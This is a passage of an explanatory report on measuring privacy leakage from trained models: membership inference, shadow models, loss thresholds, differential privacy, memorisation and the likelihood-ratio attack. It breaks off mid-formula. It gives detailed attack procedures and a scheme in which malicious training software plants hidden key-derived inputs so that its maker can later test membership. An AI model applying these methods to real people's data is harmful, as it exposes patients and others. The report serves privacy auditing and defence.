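# Measuring privacy leakage from trained models with membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction attacks

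## What a trained model can reveal about its training data

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. These examples, called training data, often include personal information such as hospital records, photographs, emails and purchases. Privacy leakage means that someone with access to the finished model can learn something about a particular person because that person's data went into it. Researchers measure leakage by attacking the model under controlled conditions and counting how often the attack succeeds. Membership inference attacks test whether a given record was in the training data. Attribute inference attacks fill in an unknown field of a partly known record, and reconstruction attacks recover training records themselves.

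### How a model learns from records

A hospital that wants software to detect pneumonia might train a model on 50,000 past patient records, each with a chest X-ray, the patient's age and sex, some medical history and a doctor's diagnosis. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It turns a record into a probability for each possible diagnosis, and these probabilities are called confidence scores. A doctor submits a new X-ray through a prediction interface and gets back an answer such as a 78% chance of pneumonia, an example from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026).

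Training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct outputs more probable. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one record. For classifiers, it is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A p of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a p of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small random batch of records, computes how their loss changes with each weight (the gradient), and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model is trained the same way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that came next.

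Each training record moves the weights towards the right answer for that record, usually many times. The model therefore does better on its training data than on new data. The difference is called the generalisation gap, and a large gap is called overfitting. Careful training shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs with the standard precautions against overfitting, and it still scored 8 percentage points lower on new photographs than on its training photographs. They also recall an older finding that neural networks can fit a dataset whose labels are entirely random. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the network can only succeed by storing something about each example, which researchers call memorisation.

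### Learning about a population and learning about a person

Much of what a model lets people infer about an individual is not leakage. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can conclude that his cancer risk is high. The studies did not violate his privacy, because researchers reached their conclusion before he was born and it would have been the same whoever took part.

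*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2016) brought membership tests to machine learning. Shokri and colleagues consider only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else from the same population. They exclude what can be inferred from patterns that hold across the population. For example, if a model learns a correlation between people's visible traits and their genetic risk of a disease, anyone can use it to guess the risk of people whose data the model's makers never held. No useful model can prevent this, because a useful model learns patterns that hold beyond its training data.

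In this report, "leakage" means whatever an observer could learn about a person only from a model trained with that person's record, and not from an otherwise identical model trained without it. Whatever the observer could learn from either model is general knowledge. This definition excludes harm from general knowledge, although an insurer who raises Mr. S's premium harms him just as much whether or not he was in the study. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field's definitions, treats it as an open debate whether population-level inference is a privacy risk. The definition does capture the risk that a person takes on by contributing data, which the holder of the data can do something about.

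### Three attacks on one hospital

Suppose Ms. K is one of the hospital's 50,000 patients. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a copy of her record uses the model to find out whether it was in the training data. In an attribute inference attack, an attacker who knows her age and sex and has her X-ray uses the model to guess another field in her record, such as her HIV status. A reconstruction attack tries to recover all or part of the X-ray itself. When a generative model, such as a language model, outputs a training record directly, this is usually called extraction.

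| What the tester wants to know | Attack that answers it | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Was this record in the training data? | Membership inference | The record |
| Did this person contribute any data? | Membership inference at the level of the person | Some or all of the person's records |
| What is the missing field in this record? | Attribute inference | The rest of the record |
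| Can anyone recover a training record? | Reconstruction | Access to the model, sometimes other training records too |
| Will a generative model output secrets of a known form, such as PINs? | Extraction, tested with canaries (fake secrets that the tester plants in the training data) | The form of the secret |

Membership can be the least serious of these disclosures, depending on whose data the model was trained on. If the training data came from the general population, learning that Ms. K was in it may reveal nothing of interest. Membership is more revealing when everyone in the training data shares a sensitive trait. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. All the patients in its training data had cancer, so a successful membership test reveals that the person tested had cancer.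 The pneumonia model is an intermediate case, because membership would show that Ms. K had been a patient at that hospital and had a chest X-ray there.

Even a harmless membership result is useful in testing, because it shows that the model holds some information specific to the record. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also notes that attackers can build data extraction on top of membership inference.

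### The precedent in genetics

Membership tests were used before machine learning models became their target. NIST traces the idea to *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008), which studied pooled DNA. Geneticists look for the causes of disease by comparing patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. Many studies published only the frequency of each variant across all participants, partly because researchers expected the average to hide individuals.

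Homer and colleagues' test needs the person's own genetic profile, the pooled frequencies, and frequencies from a reference population of similar ancestry. For each SNP j it computes

D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

where Y_j is the person's own frequency of the variant (0, 0.5 or 1, since people carry two copies of most of the genome), Pop_j is the frequency in the reference population and M_j the frequency in the pool. Say the variant has a frequency of 0.30 in the reference population and 0.32 in the pool, and the person carries two copies, so that Y_j = 1. Then D_j = 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. The pool leans very slightly towards this person. One such lean means nothing, since chance produces them in both directions, but for a person outside the pool they should cancel out over 500,000 SNPs, and for a contributor they add up. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people's DNA, the test picked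 out every contributor with no false positives, including people who had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. It was less clean in mixtures of two, where close relatives of a contributor also tested positive.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded quickly, removing the pooled statistics of individual studies from public access in August 2008. It pointed out that an attacker would first need a profile of at least 10,000 SNPs from the person in question, and would learn only that the person belonged to, for instance, the disease group (NIH, 2008). About ten years later the agency reopened most of the data. According to NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, it knew of no case in which anyone had used the method outside research meant to demonstrate it, though it wanted extra protection for studies of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. Homer and colleagues measured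 what an attacker with the right data could do, not how often anyone tries, and the same caution applies to other attack results.

### The membership game

Researchers score membership attacks with a game borrowed from cryptography, played between a challenger, who runs the test, and an attacker. Carlini and colleagues' version goes as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it. This is the target model, the one whose leakage is in question.
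2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set (a non-member).
3. The challenger hands over the record, without saying how the coin fell, and gives the attacker access to the model.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member", and wins the round if the guess is right.

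An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the rounds, so Salem and colleagues report the attacker's advantage, which for this game is twice the win rate minus one. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

Small details of the set-up can let an attacker score well even when the model has leaked nothing. Salem and colleagues give an example, adapted here to hospital records. Suppose half of all the records in the population are identical blank forms. Any large training set will almost certainly contain a blank form, and the challenger, who must take non-members from outside the training set, can then never present one as a non-member. An attacker who answers "member" to every blank form and "non-member" to everything else wins about 75% of the rounds without consulting the model. A tester therefore has to check how well an attacker could do without the model, and count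 only the improvement on that.

The risk that the game measures also depends on how the record is chosen. If the challenger picks it at random, the game measures the average risk across everybody. If the record is fixed in advance, the game measures the risk to that person. If the attacker chooses, they will pick an unusual record, such as that of a patient with a rare condition, and the game measures the worst case.

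A win rate also combines two kinds of error, so testers report two numbers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. If an attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and it labels 300 of the members and 10 of the non-members as members, its TPR is 30% and its FPR is 1%. Most attacks give each record a score and label it a member if the score is above a threshold set by the tester. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. An attack that guesses at random has equal rates at any threshold, so a TPR above the FPR is evidence of leakage.

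### What the attacker can see

Step 3 of the game leaves open what "access to the model" means. The answer is part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker can see, know and change. The main possibilities, from weakest to strongest, are these:

- Labels only. The attacker submits records and sees just the verdict, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Some spam filters work this way.
- Confidence scores. The attacker also sees the probabilities. Together with the labels-only case, researchers call this black-box access.
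- Weights. The attacker has the model itself and can inspect its internals, which is white-box access. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has it, and so may the owner of a phone with a model stored on it.
- Training updates. The attacker watches the weights change during training. This can happen when several hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of patient records.

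An attacker with partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights, has grey-box access. Most membership attacks also assume the attacker has some data similar to the training data.

Researchers disagree about which of these to take seriously. Knolle and colleagues leave out attackers who see weights or updates, arguing that a careful medical deployment would not expose them. Their own attacks can work from a single query about the target record, which any user could make. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, plan for an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the weights and may even control all the other training records, because models end up on people's phones and crowdsourced data can come from anyone. The choice depends on how the hospital will release its model, since a labels-only test that finds little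 leakage is no evidence about a model that anyone can download.

### Differential privacy

Attacks can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack cannot show that it does not, since a better one may exist. Differential privacy (DP) comes at the problem from the other side, with a mathematical guarantee about the training algorithm. Let M be a randomised algorithm, here the whole training process, whose output is a model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

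Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. An ε of 0.1 permits a change of about 11%, an ε of 1 permits a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 10 permits a factor of about 22,000, which on its face is a very weak guarantee. Abadi and colleagues prefer a δ below one divided by the number of records, so below 0.00002 for the hospital.

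The inequality formalizes the earlier thought experiment, which compared one training run with Ms. K's record to one without it. A model trained under this guarantee can still learn that smoking causes cancer, because that conclusion does not depend on any single patient. The inequality also limits how well any membership attack can succeed, whatever the attacker knows. The protection applies to whatever unit the two datasets differ in. If that unit is one X-ray and Ms. K contributed five, her protection as a person is weaker than the stated ε implies.

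The most widely used algorithm for training models under this guarantee is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it limits each record's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights. An accounting procedure then combines the privacy loss from all the steps into a final ε and δ.

The proven ε is an upper bound on the privacy loss, and its value depends partly on the method used to calculate it. For the same training run of 10,000 steps, each sampling 1% of the records, Abadi and colleagues' accounting gave an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier method gave about 9.34.

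## The basic membership test: shadow models, loss thresholds and overfitting

To find out how much a particular model leaks, a tester has to play the membership game against it. Shokri and colleagues' *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* introduced the first general way to do this. The attacker has only black-box access and has to judge whether the target model's confidence scores for Ms. K's record are typical of a training record. But the attacker doesn't know which records the hospital used for training, and so doesn't know what scores are typical of them.

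### Training imitations of the target

The attacker can get around this by training shadow models, which imitate the target. Because the attacker chooses the training data, they know which records each shadow model trained on and can study how these models behave on members and non-members. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target's training data and trains several shadow models on different samples of them, using the algorithm that produced the target. If the target comes from a cloud service that keeps its algorithm secret, the attacker can send the shadow data to the same service.
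2. The attacker submits to each shadow model its own training records and an equal number of records from outside its training set, and labels the resulting scores "in" or "out".
3. The attacker sorts these labelled scores by the true class of the record and trains one attack classifier for each class. An attack classifier takes a list of scores and returns "in" or "out".
4. The attacker submits the record in question to the target model and passes the scores to the attack classifier for that record's class.

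The attacker needs a separate classifier for each class because typical scores differ between classes. A pneumonia model may give a score of 99% to almost any healthy X-ray, whether or not it was in the training data, and much lower scores to new cases of a rare disease. A score of 99% is therefore much stronger evidence of membership for a rare-disease X-ray than for a healthy one.

This assumes that models trained the same way on similar data behave similarly on their members. Shokri and colleagues tested the assumption on six kinds of data, with 10 to 100 shadow models for each.

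### Where the shadow data comes from

An attacker may have no hospital records to train shadow models on, so Shokri and colleagues tried three substitutes.

One way to get shadow data is to synthesise records by querying the target. The attacker starts with a random record, picks a class and changes some of the fields at random. The attacker keeps the change if the target's confidence in that class does not fall, and otherwise discards it and tries another. After ten failures in a row, the attacker halves the number of fields to change. Once the target ranks the chosen class first, with a confidence above 20%, the record becomes a candidate for the shadow data. The reasoning is that records the target classifies confidently probably resemble the ones it trained on. Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average in an experiment with shopping data, and the search may fail for complicated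 inputs such as high-resolution images.

An attacker who knows how common each value of each field is can generate synthetic records without querying the model, by drawing each field independently. The records have the right frequencies for each field but no correlations between fields, so a synthetic patient might be four years old and have a history of prostate cancer.

The last substitute is noisy real data, which is similar to the target's training data but does not match it exactly. Shokri and colleagues simulated this by replacing 10% or 20% of the fields in real records with random values.

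### What the attack achieved in 2016

Shokri and colleagues tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, so blind guessing is right 50% of the time. They mostly report precision (the share of records labelled as members that are members) and recall (another name for the TPR).

Shokri and colleagues' main experiment used shopping records with 600 yes/no fields, one for each product a customer might have bought. The models sorted customers into 100 shopping styles. The researchers trained them on 10,000 records using Google's and Amazon's cloud services with default settings, then attacked them. They report a median attack accuracy of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, but these figures are the median precision across the 100 classes, with recall close to 100%. Against the Amazon model, the attack caught nearly every member but mislabelled roughly 35 out of every 100 non-members as members.

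The same caution applies to the result with synthetic shadow data, which they summarise as 90% accuracy against the Google model. Precision was 90%, close to the 94% they got with real shadow data, but recall fell from 99% to 53%. Across members and non-members together, about 73% of guesses were correct, against 96% with real shadow data. Shadow data drawn from population statistics, a cruder way of making fake records, produced a better attack by that measure, with about 87% of guesses correct (80% precision and 99% recall).

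Noise in the shadow data only slightly reduced the attack's precision. Against a Google model that classified people by the places they had visited, precision was 68% with clean shadow data, 67% with 10% noise and 61% with 20% noise.

The most sensitive data came from Texas hospitals. Each record described an inpatient stay, including diagnoses and causes of injury, and the model predicted which of 100 procedures the patient had undergone. The membership inference attack's precision was 66% overall, above 70% for half of the procedures, and above 85% for more than 20 of them.

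These results come from the services and small neural networks of 2016, many of which overfitted badly. Google's shopping model correctly classified 99.9% of its training records and 66% of new ones, and Google retired the service in 2018. The even split between members and non-members also makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls this split unrealistic because members are usually a small part of the population an attacker would search. If one candidate in 100 were a member, an attack with the error rates found on the Amazon model would be wrong about 97% of the people it flagged as members.

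### Classes, overfitting and the first defences

The attack's success depended heavily on the number of classes. Shokri and colleagues divided the same shopping records into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 styles and had Google train a model for each division.

| Number of classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
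| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The attack was barely better than random guessing when the model had two classes. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to remember more about its training data and also gives the attacker more scores to examine. The table can't show how much each of these matters, because the generalisation gap also grows with the number of classes, from 1.5 to 34 percentage points.

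Overfitting doesn't fully explain leakage. In the main experiment, the gap between training and test accuracy was 34 points for the Google model and 47 for the default Amazon model, yet the Google model leaked more. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a larger gap means more leakage only among models of the same type.

They also tried several defences on a neural network they had trained on the shopping data, against which the attack was 92% accurate. Returning scores for only the top three classes did not change the attack's accuracy, rounding the scores to one decimal place lowered it to 89%, and returning only the label lowered it to 66%. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training so that the model fits individual records less closely, worked better. A moderate amount lowered the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%.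 A larger amount lowered the attack's accuracy to 53%, but the model's accuracy fell to 63%. On the hospital data, the strongest setting nearly stopped the attack, but the model's accuracy on new records fell from 55% to 35%.

Later work makes the label-only defence look weaker. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that members tend to lie further than non-members from the model's decision boundary, where its predicted label changes. An attacker can estimate that distance from predicted labels alone, and the resulting attacks sometimes beat earlier ones that used the model's scores.

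### Doing it with less

Training dozens of shadow models takes a lot of computation, and the attacker needs suitable data and some idea of how the target was built. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) removed these requirements one at a time.

ML-Leaks first tested an attack with a single shadow model and a single attack classifier, which looked only at the three highest class scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this attack had a precision and recall of 95%, compared with 95% and 94% for the original method, which used 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers. Giving the shadow model half or twice as many parameters as the target made little difference. A shadow model of an entirely different type did not work well, but combining several types into one composite shadow model mostly restored the attack's performance.

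The next attack dropped the requirement for similar data. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts produced an attack classifier that worked on the CIFAR-100 photograph model, with 94% precision and 93% recall. The attack classifier's only input is three of the model's output scores, so a rule learned on text will transfer to images if both models give their members one very high score and two tiny ones. The transfer failed for pairs of datasets without this shared pattern.

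Finally, Salem and colleagues removed the need for shadow models. Their attacker answers "member" if the target model's highest score for a record is above a threshold. No single threshold worked for every dataset, so they submitted 1,000 random inputs, such as images of pure noise, and set the threshold so that 10% of them scored above it. The attack worked on most datasets, with slightly lower precision than the shadow-model attacks, and failed on some.

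Most of these strong results came from target models that generalised very poorly. The CIFAR-100 model classified 22% of new photographs correctly, 78 points below its accuracy on its training data. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the attack's precision from 95% to 61% and the model's accuracy by only one point. On census data, where the gap between training and test accuracy was 2 points, the attack was no better than guessing.

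### The generalisation gap as an attack

A single loss threshold can work nearly as well as a hundred shadow models, so the attack must be exploiting something simple. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) identifies it as overfitting.

They start from a slightly different membership game. On tails, the challenger draws the record from the whole population and doesn't exclude the training records. This removes the blank-form trick from the previous section, because without the model a record is now equally likely under heads and tails. Since the attacker wins by labelling a member as a member or a non-member as a non-member, the win rate is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, and the attacker's advantage, twice the win rate minus one, reduces to

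advantage = TPR − FPR.

Now suppose that the model's loss on a record is never more than some number B. Consider an attacker who looks up the loss and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. A record that the model handles badly will probably get the answer "non-member", and one that it handles perfectly will always get "member". Averaged over the training data, the attacker wrongly answers "non-member" for a share L_train/B of the members, where L_train is the average loss on training records. For new records, with average loss L_new, the share of "non-member" answers is L_new/B. So

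TPR = 1 − L_train/B

FPR = 1 − L_new/B

advantage = TPR − FPR = (L_new − L_train)/B.

The numerator is the generalisation gap, measured in loss, so the attacker's advantage is exactly that gap divided by B for any model and any data.

The simplest loss for a classifier is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so B is 1. The attacker then labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. Suppose a model is right on 100% of its training records and 80% of new ones. The attacker labels every member correctly, so the TPR is 1, but also labels 80% of non-members as members, so the FPR is 0.8. The advantage is 0.2, the same as the gap in accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on members and non-members, is 60%.

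This rule is a useful baseline for the results on the Google shopping models. With equal numbers of members and non-members, and the accuracies in the table above, its precision would have been 50.4%, 53.6% and 56.1% for 2, 10 and 20 classes. The shadow-model attack did hardly any better, with 50.5%, 55.0% and 59.0%. With 50 and 100 classes, the rule would have reached only 59.1% and 60.3%, far below the attack's 86.0% and 93.5%, so most of the leakage from those two models was in the confidence scores.

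The gap can even explain the 66% accuracy the attack still achieved when the defended shopping model returned only labels. That model was right on 66% of new records. If it was right on nearly all of its training records, the simple rule would also be correct about 66% of the time.

Yeom and colleagues also tested an attack that uses the model's actual training loss, which became the standard simple baseline. The attacker submits the record once, computes its cross-entropy loss and answers "member" if the loss is below the average training loss, which developers often publish. The theorem does not cover this attack because cross-entropy has no upper limit, but the results were fairly close to those of the shadow-model attack.

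| Dataset | Precision of the loss threshold | Precision of the shadow-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 69.4% | 72–74% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 87.4% | above 99% |

The loss threshold's recall was above 99% throughout. It also has the practical advantage of involving no randomness. Two testers who train their own shadow models will often flag different people as members, because each training run starts from different random choices. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found this disagreement in every attack it compared except the loss threshold. However, a single threshold treats easy and hard records alike, and it does badly when the tester allows very few false positives.

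For models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, Yeom and colleagues derived the best threshold assuming normally distributed errors. If errors on new patients are typically twice as large as on training patients, the attacker should answer "member" when the error is under about 1.4 times the typical training error. This threshold gives a TPR of 83%, an FPR of 50% and an advantage of about 0.32.

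### Leakage without a gap

Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage, since any generalization gap gives an attacker some advantage. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) attacked more than 1,000 models and found that attack success clearly tended to rise with the gap, but could differ by up to ten times between models with the same gap. The gap indicates what the crudest attacker can achieve on average, but does not limit what a better attacker can do.

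Yeom and colleagues proved this with an example. Suppose the hospital buys its training software from a malicious company. For each patient's record, the software uses a secret key to compute a meaningless input and a random label, then adds the pair to the training data. It repeats this with two more keys. The network learns these pairs as well as how to detect pneumonia. Later, someone at the company who has Ms. K's record computes her three meaningless inputs, submits them and checks the labels. If all three match, she was almost certainly in the training data, because with ten classes a non-member would match all three about one time in a thousand. In tests on image classifiers with enough parameters, the advantage was at least 0.9, and accuracy on new images fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. The digit classifier leaked about as much as the others, though the gap between its training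 and test accuracy was under 2 points.

That result is a warning about training software from untrusted sources, but it doesn't show whether honestly trained models leak. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) showed that they can, using ordinary models whose accuracy on training and new records differed by less than one percentage point. They attacked only records with few close neighbours, judging closeness by how shadow models represented the records internally. For each of these records, they trained shadow models without it and measured their losses on it. If the target model's loss on the record was lower than almost all of those losses (a p-value below 0.01), they concluded that the target had trained on it.

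The search picked out only 13 of 20,000 records in a census dataset, 5 of 200 in a breast cancer dataset and 16 of 20,000 images of digits. Long and colleagues then tested each record against 100 target models, half of which had trained on it. For the digits, the attack had a precision of 93% and a recall of 74%. For the cancer patients, precision was 89% but recall was only 3%, with eight correct identifications and one false one. For the census records, precision was 74% and recall was 5%. The evidence is therefore strong for the few digit images but thin for the census and cancer records.

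Two further findings suggest that the usual remedies for overfitting do not fully prevent membership inference. Training the digit model for ten times as long raised its accuracy on new images from 96% to 98% and left the gap between its accuracy on training and new images at about one percentage point, yet the attack's recall rose from 6% to 74%. Regularisation cut the number of vulnerable digits from 52 to 1 under a looser selection rule, but the attack could still identify the remaining one in some models. Long and colleagues could also sometimes detect a record without submitting it to the model. For one person in the census data, the direct test never succeeded at the strict threshold, while a combination of queries about synthetic people succeeded in 14% of cases with no false positives.

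They argue that a record leaks when it influences the model in a way that no similar record in the training data could have. Later studies are consistent with this. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes work by Khalil and colleagues, who found that the vulnerable records in well-generalised models are often unusual for their class. The 2026 audits of medical models found the same pattern among vulnerable patients.

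### Why a good model may have to memorise

One might hope that better training methods will eventually stop models from storing anything about individual records. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason to doubt it. He begins by defining what it means to memorise a label. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and a record i with features x_i and label y_i,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S predicts y_i for x_i] − Pr[model trained on S without record i predicts y_i for x_i].

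The memorisation score uses the previous section's comparison between a model trained with Ms. K's record and one trained without it, and measures how much more often the first gets her diagnosis right. If the model is right 95% of the time with her record and 10% of the time without it, her score is 0.85.

Feldman shows that the average of this score over the training data equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from a negligible difference in dataset size. This helps explain how Long and colleagues could succeed. A gap of one percentage point on 10,000 training records means that the scores add up to about 100. The same gap could come from small scores spread over everyone, or from 100 people whose labels are completely memorised while the other 9,900 have scores of zero.

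The argument that memorisation may be necessary rests on rare cases. Real datasets often contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of many rare ones. Suppose that exactly one of the hospital's 50,000 X-rays shows a strange shadow in the lower lung, and that the patient had pneumonia. If about one patient in 50,000 has such a shadow, the model will probably encounter it again and should learn the diagnosis, but if the shadow is a fluke that will never recur, learning it is useless. The training algorithm can't distinguish these possibilities from a single example. If it ignores all such cases, it will get the recurring ones wrong, so the most accurate policy is to memorise them all, including the useless ones.

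The accuracy a model loses by not memorising depends on how long the tail is. Feldman works through a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training records. About 17% of the records are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the expected error. In a problem with ten classes and a best possible error of about 15%, a learner that doesn't memorise these records loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

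The theorem assumes that a rare case's label is hard to predict from the other records. If the strange shadow looks enough like ordinary pneumonia, the model can get it right without memorising anything. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. There is some direct evidence that they do. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for training images whose labels a network had memorised and whose removal made it worse at particular new images. They found many such pairs of training and new images in standard image collections, and the two images usually looked alike. Some of the other memorised images were outliers or had wrong labels, as the theory predicts.

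Differentially private training with a small ε prevents a model from memorising individual labels, which can reduce its accuracy. In one comparison that Feldman cites, a private model correctly classified 82.7% of photographs of house numbers, against 92.8% for the same model without privacy. Private models' errors tend to be on unusual examples, so in medicine the patients who would gain most from the protection may also get the least accurate diagnoses.

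## Calibrating the test to each record and scoring it at low error rates

If a model memorises only a few unusual records, an average over everyone can hide the risk to those people. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right for a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same average accuracy, since 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%. However, attack B is practically useless, while attack A would expose 50 of the hospital's 50,000 patients with certainty.

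### Scoring at low false-positive rates

The loss-threshold attack from the previous section is more like attack B. Carlini and colleagues ran it on their CIFAR-10 classifier, the one that scored 8 points lower on new photographs, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 60%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members. Easy photographs have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, but photographs it did train on very rarely have a high loss. The attack can therefore rule out membership but almost never confirm it.

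Suppose the hospital's 50,000 patients come from a region of 5 million people, and an attacker tests everyone. At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 10%, the attack wrongly flags 495,000 people, far more than the number of members it could find. At an FPR of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 4,950. If it still catches 10% of the members at that FPR, or 5,000 people, about half of the people it flags are members.

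Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed, low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the loss attack's TPR was 0%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. They prefer this measure to precision because precision also depends on the share of members among the people tested, which an attacker often doesn't know.

They also recommend plotting the whole ROC curve, which shows the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. On linear axes, all FPRs below 1% fall in the leftmost hundredth of the plot, so two attacks that differ greatly there can look identical. Logarithmic axes give each factor of ten the same width, so the range from 0.001% to 0.01% is as wide as the one from 10% to 100%.

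Many papers summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the AUC weights all FPRs equally, and more than half of it comes from FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would operate. Attack A has a lower AUC than the loss attack.

Measuring a low FPR takes many non-members. With 25,000 of them, an FPR of 0.1% means 25 false positives. An FPR of 0.001% means 0.25, so a TPR reported at that rate is in practice the TPR with no false positives.

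### Comparing a record with itself

The loss attack does badly at low FPRs because it applies the same loss threshold to every record. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded each image's loss in the models that had trained on it and in those that had not. Some images had a low loss even in models that had not trained on them, while others had a high one. Images also differed in how easy they were to fit, and some kept a fairly high loss even in models that had trained on them.

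The hospital's X-ray with the strange shadow may get a confidence of 10% from models trained without it and 95% from models trained with it. A confidence of 95% is then strong evidence that a model was trained on it, although almost any healthy X-ray scores higher.

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which compares the target model's score on a record with the record's scores from models trained with and without it. The attack has five steps.

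1. The tester trains N shadow models on random samples of the available data, chosen so that each record is in the training set of half the models. For any one record, these are its "in" models and its "out" models. The same N models serve for every record in the dataset.
2. The tester submits the record to each shadow model, notes the confidence p in the record's true class, and converts it to the logit φ = log(p/(1 − p)).
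3. The tester fits one Gaussian (bell curve) to the logits from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models. This takes only four numbers, the means μ_in and μ_out and the standard deviations σ_in and σ_out.
4. The tester submits the record to the target model and computes its logit, φ_obs.
5. The tester divides the height of the "in" curve at φ_obs by the height of the "out" curve there. If this likelihood ratio is above a chosen threshold, the verdict is "member".

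Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, and losses are also badly skewed, so neither fits a Gaussian well. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), stretches both ends of the confidence scale, so that confidences of 50%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% become 0, 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, and the results look roughly Gaussian. When p is very close to 1, a computer loses precision in calculating 1 − p, so Carlini and colleagues add up the confidences of all the other classes instead. The statistics they compared had AUCs between 68% and 72%, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

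LiRA divides one curve by the other because of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. When a tester chooses between two fully specified hypotheses, no test with the same FPR has a higher TPR than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio. Here the hypotheses are that the model was trained on this record and that it was not. The ratio is impossible to compute for all of a model's weights, so LiRA computes it for a single number, the logit. The resulting test is the best possible one based on that number only if the two curves are correct.

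### One record, worked through

Suppose Ms. K's X-ray gets an average logit of 4 from the "in" models and 2 from the "out" models, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A typical model then gives her correct diagnosis about 98% confidence if it trained on her record and 88% if it did not. The hospital's model gives it 98.9%, a logit of 4.5.

For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the likelihood ratio is

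exp([(φ_obs − μ_out)² − (φ_obs − μ_in)²] / 2σ²).

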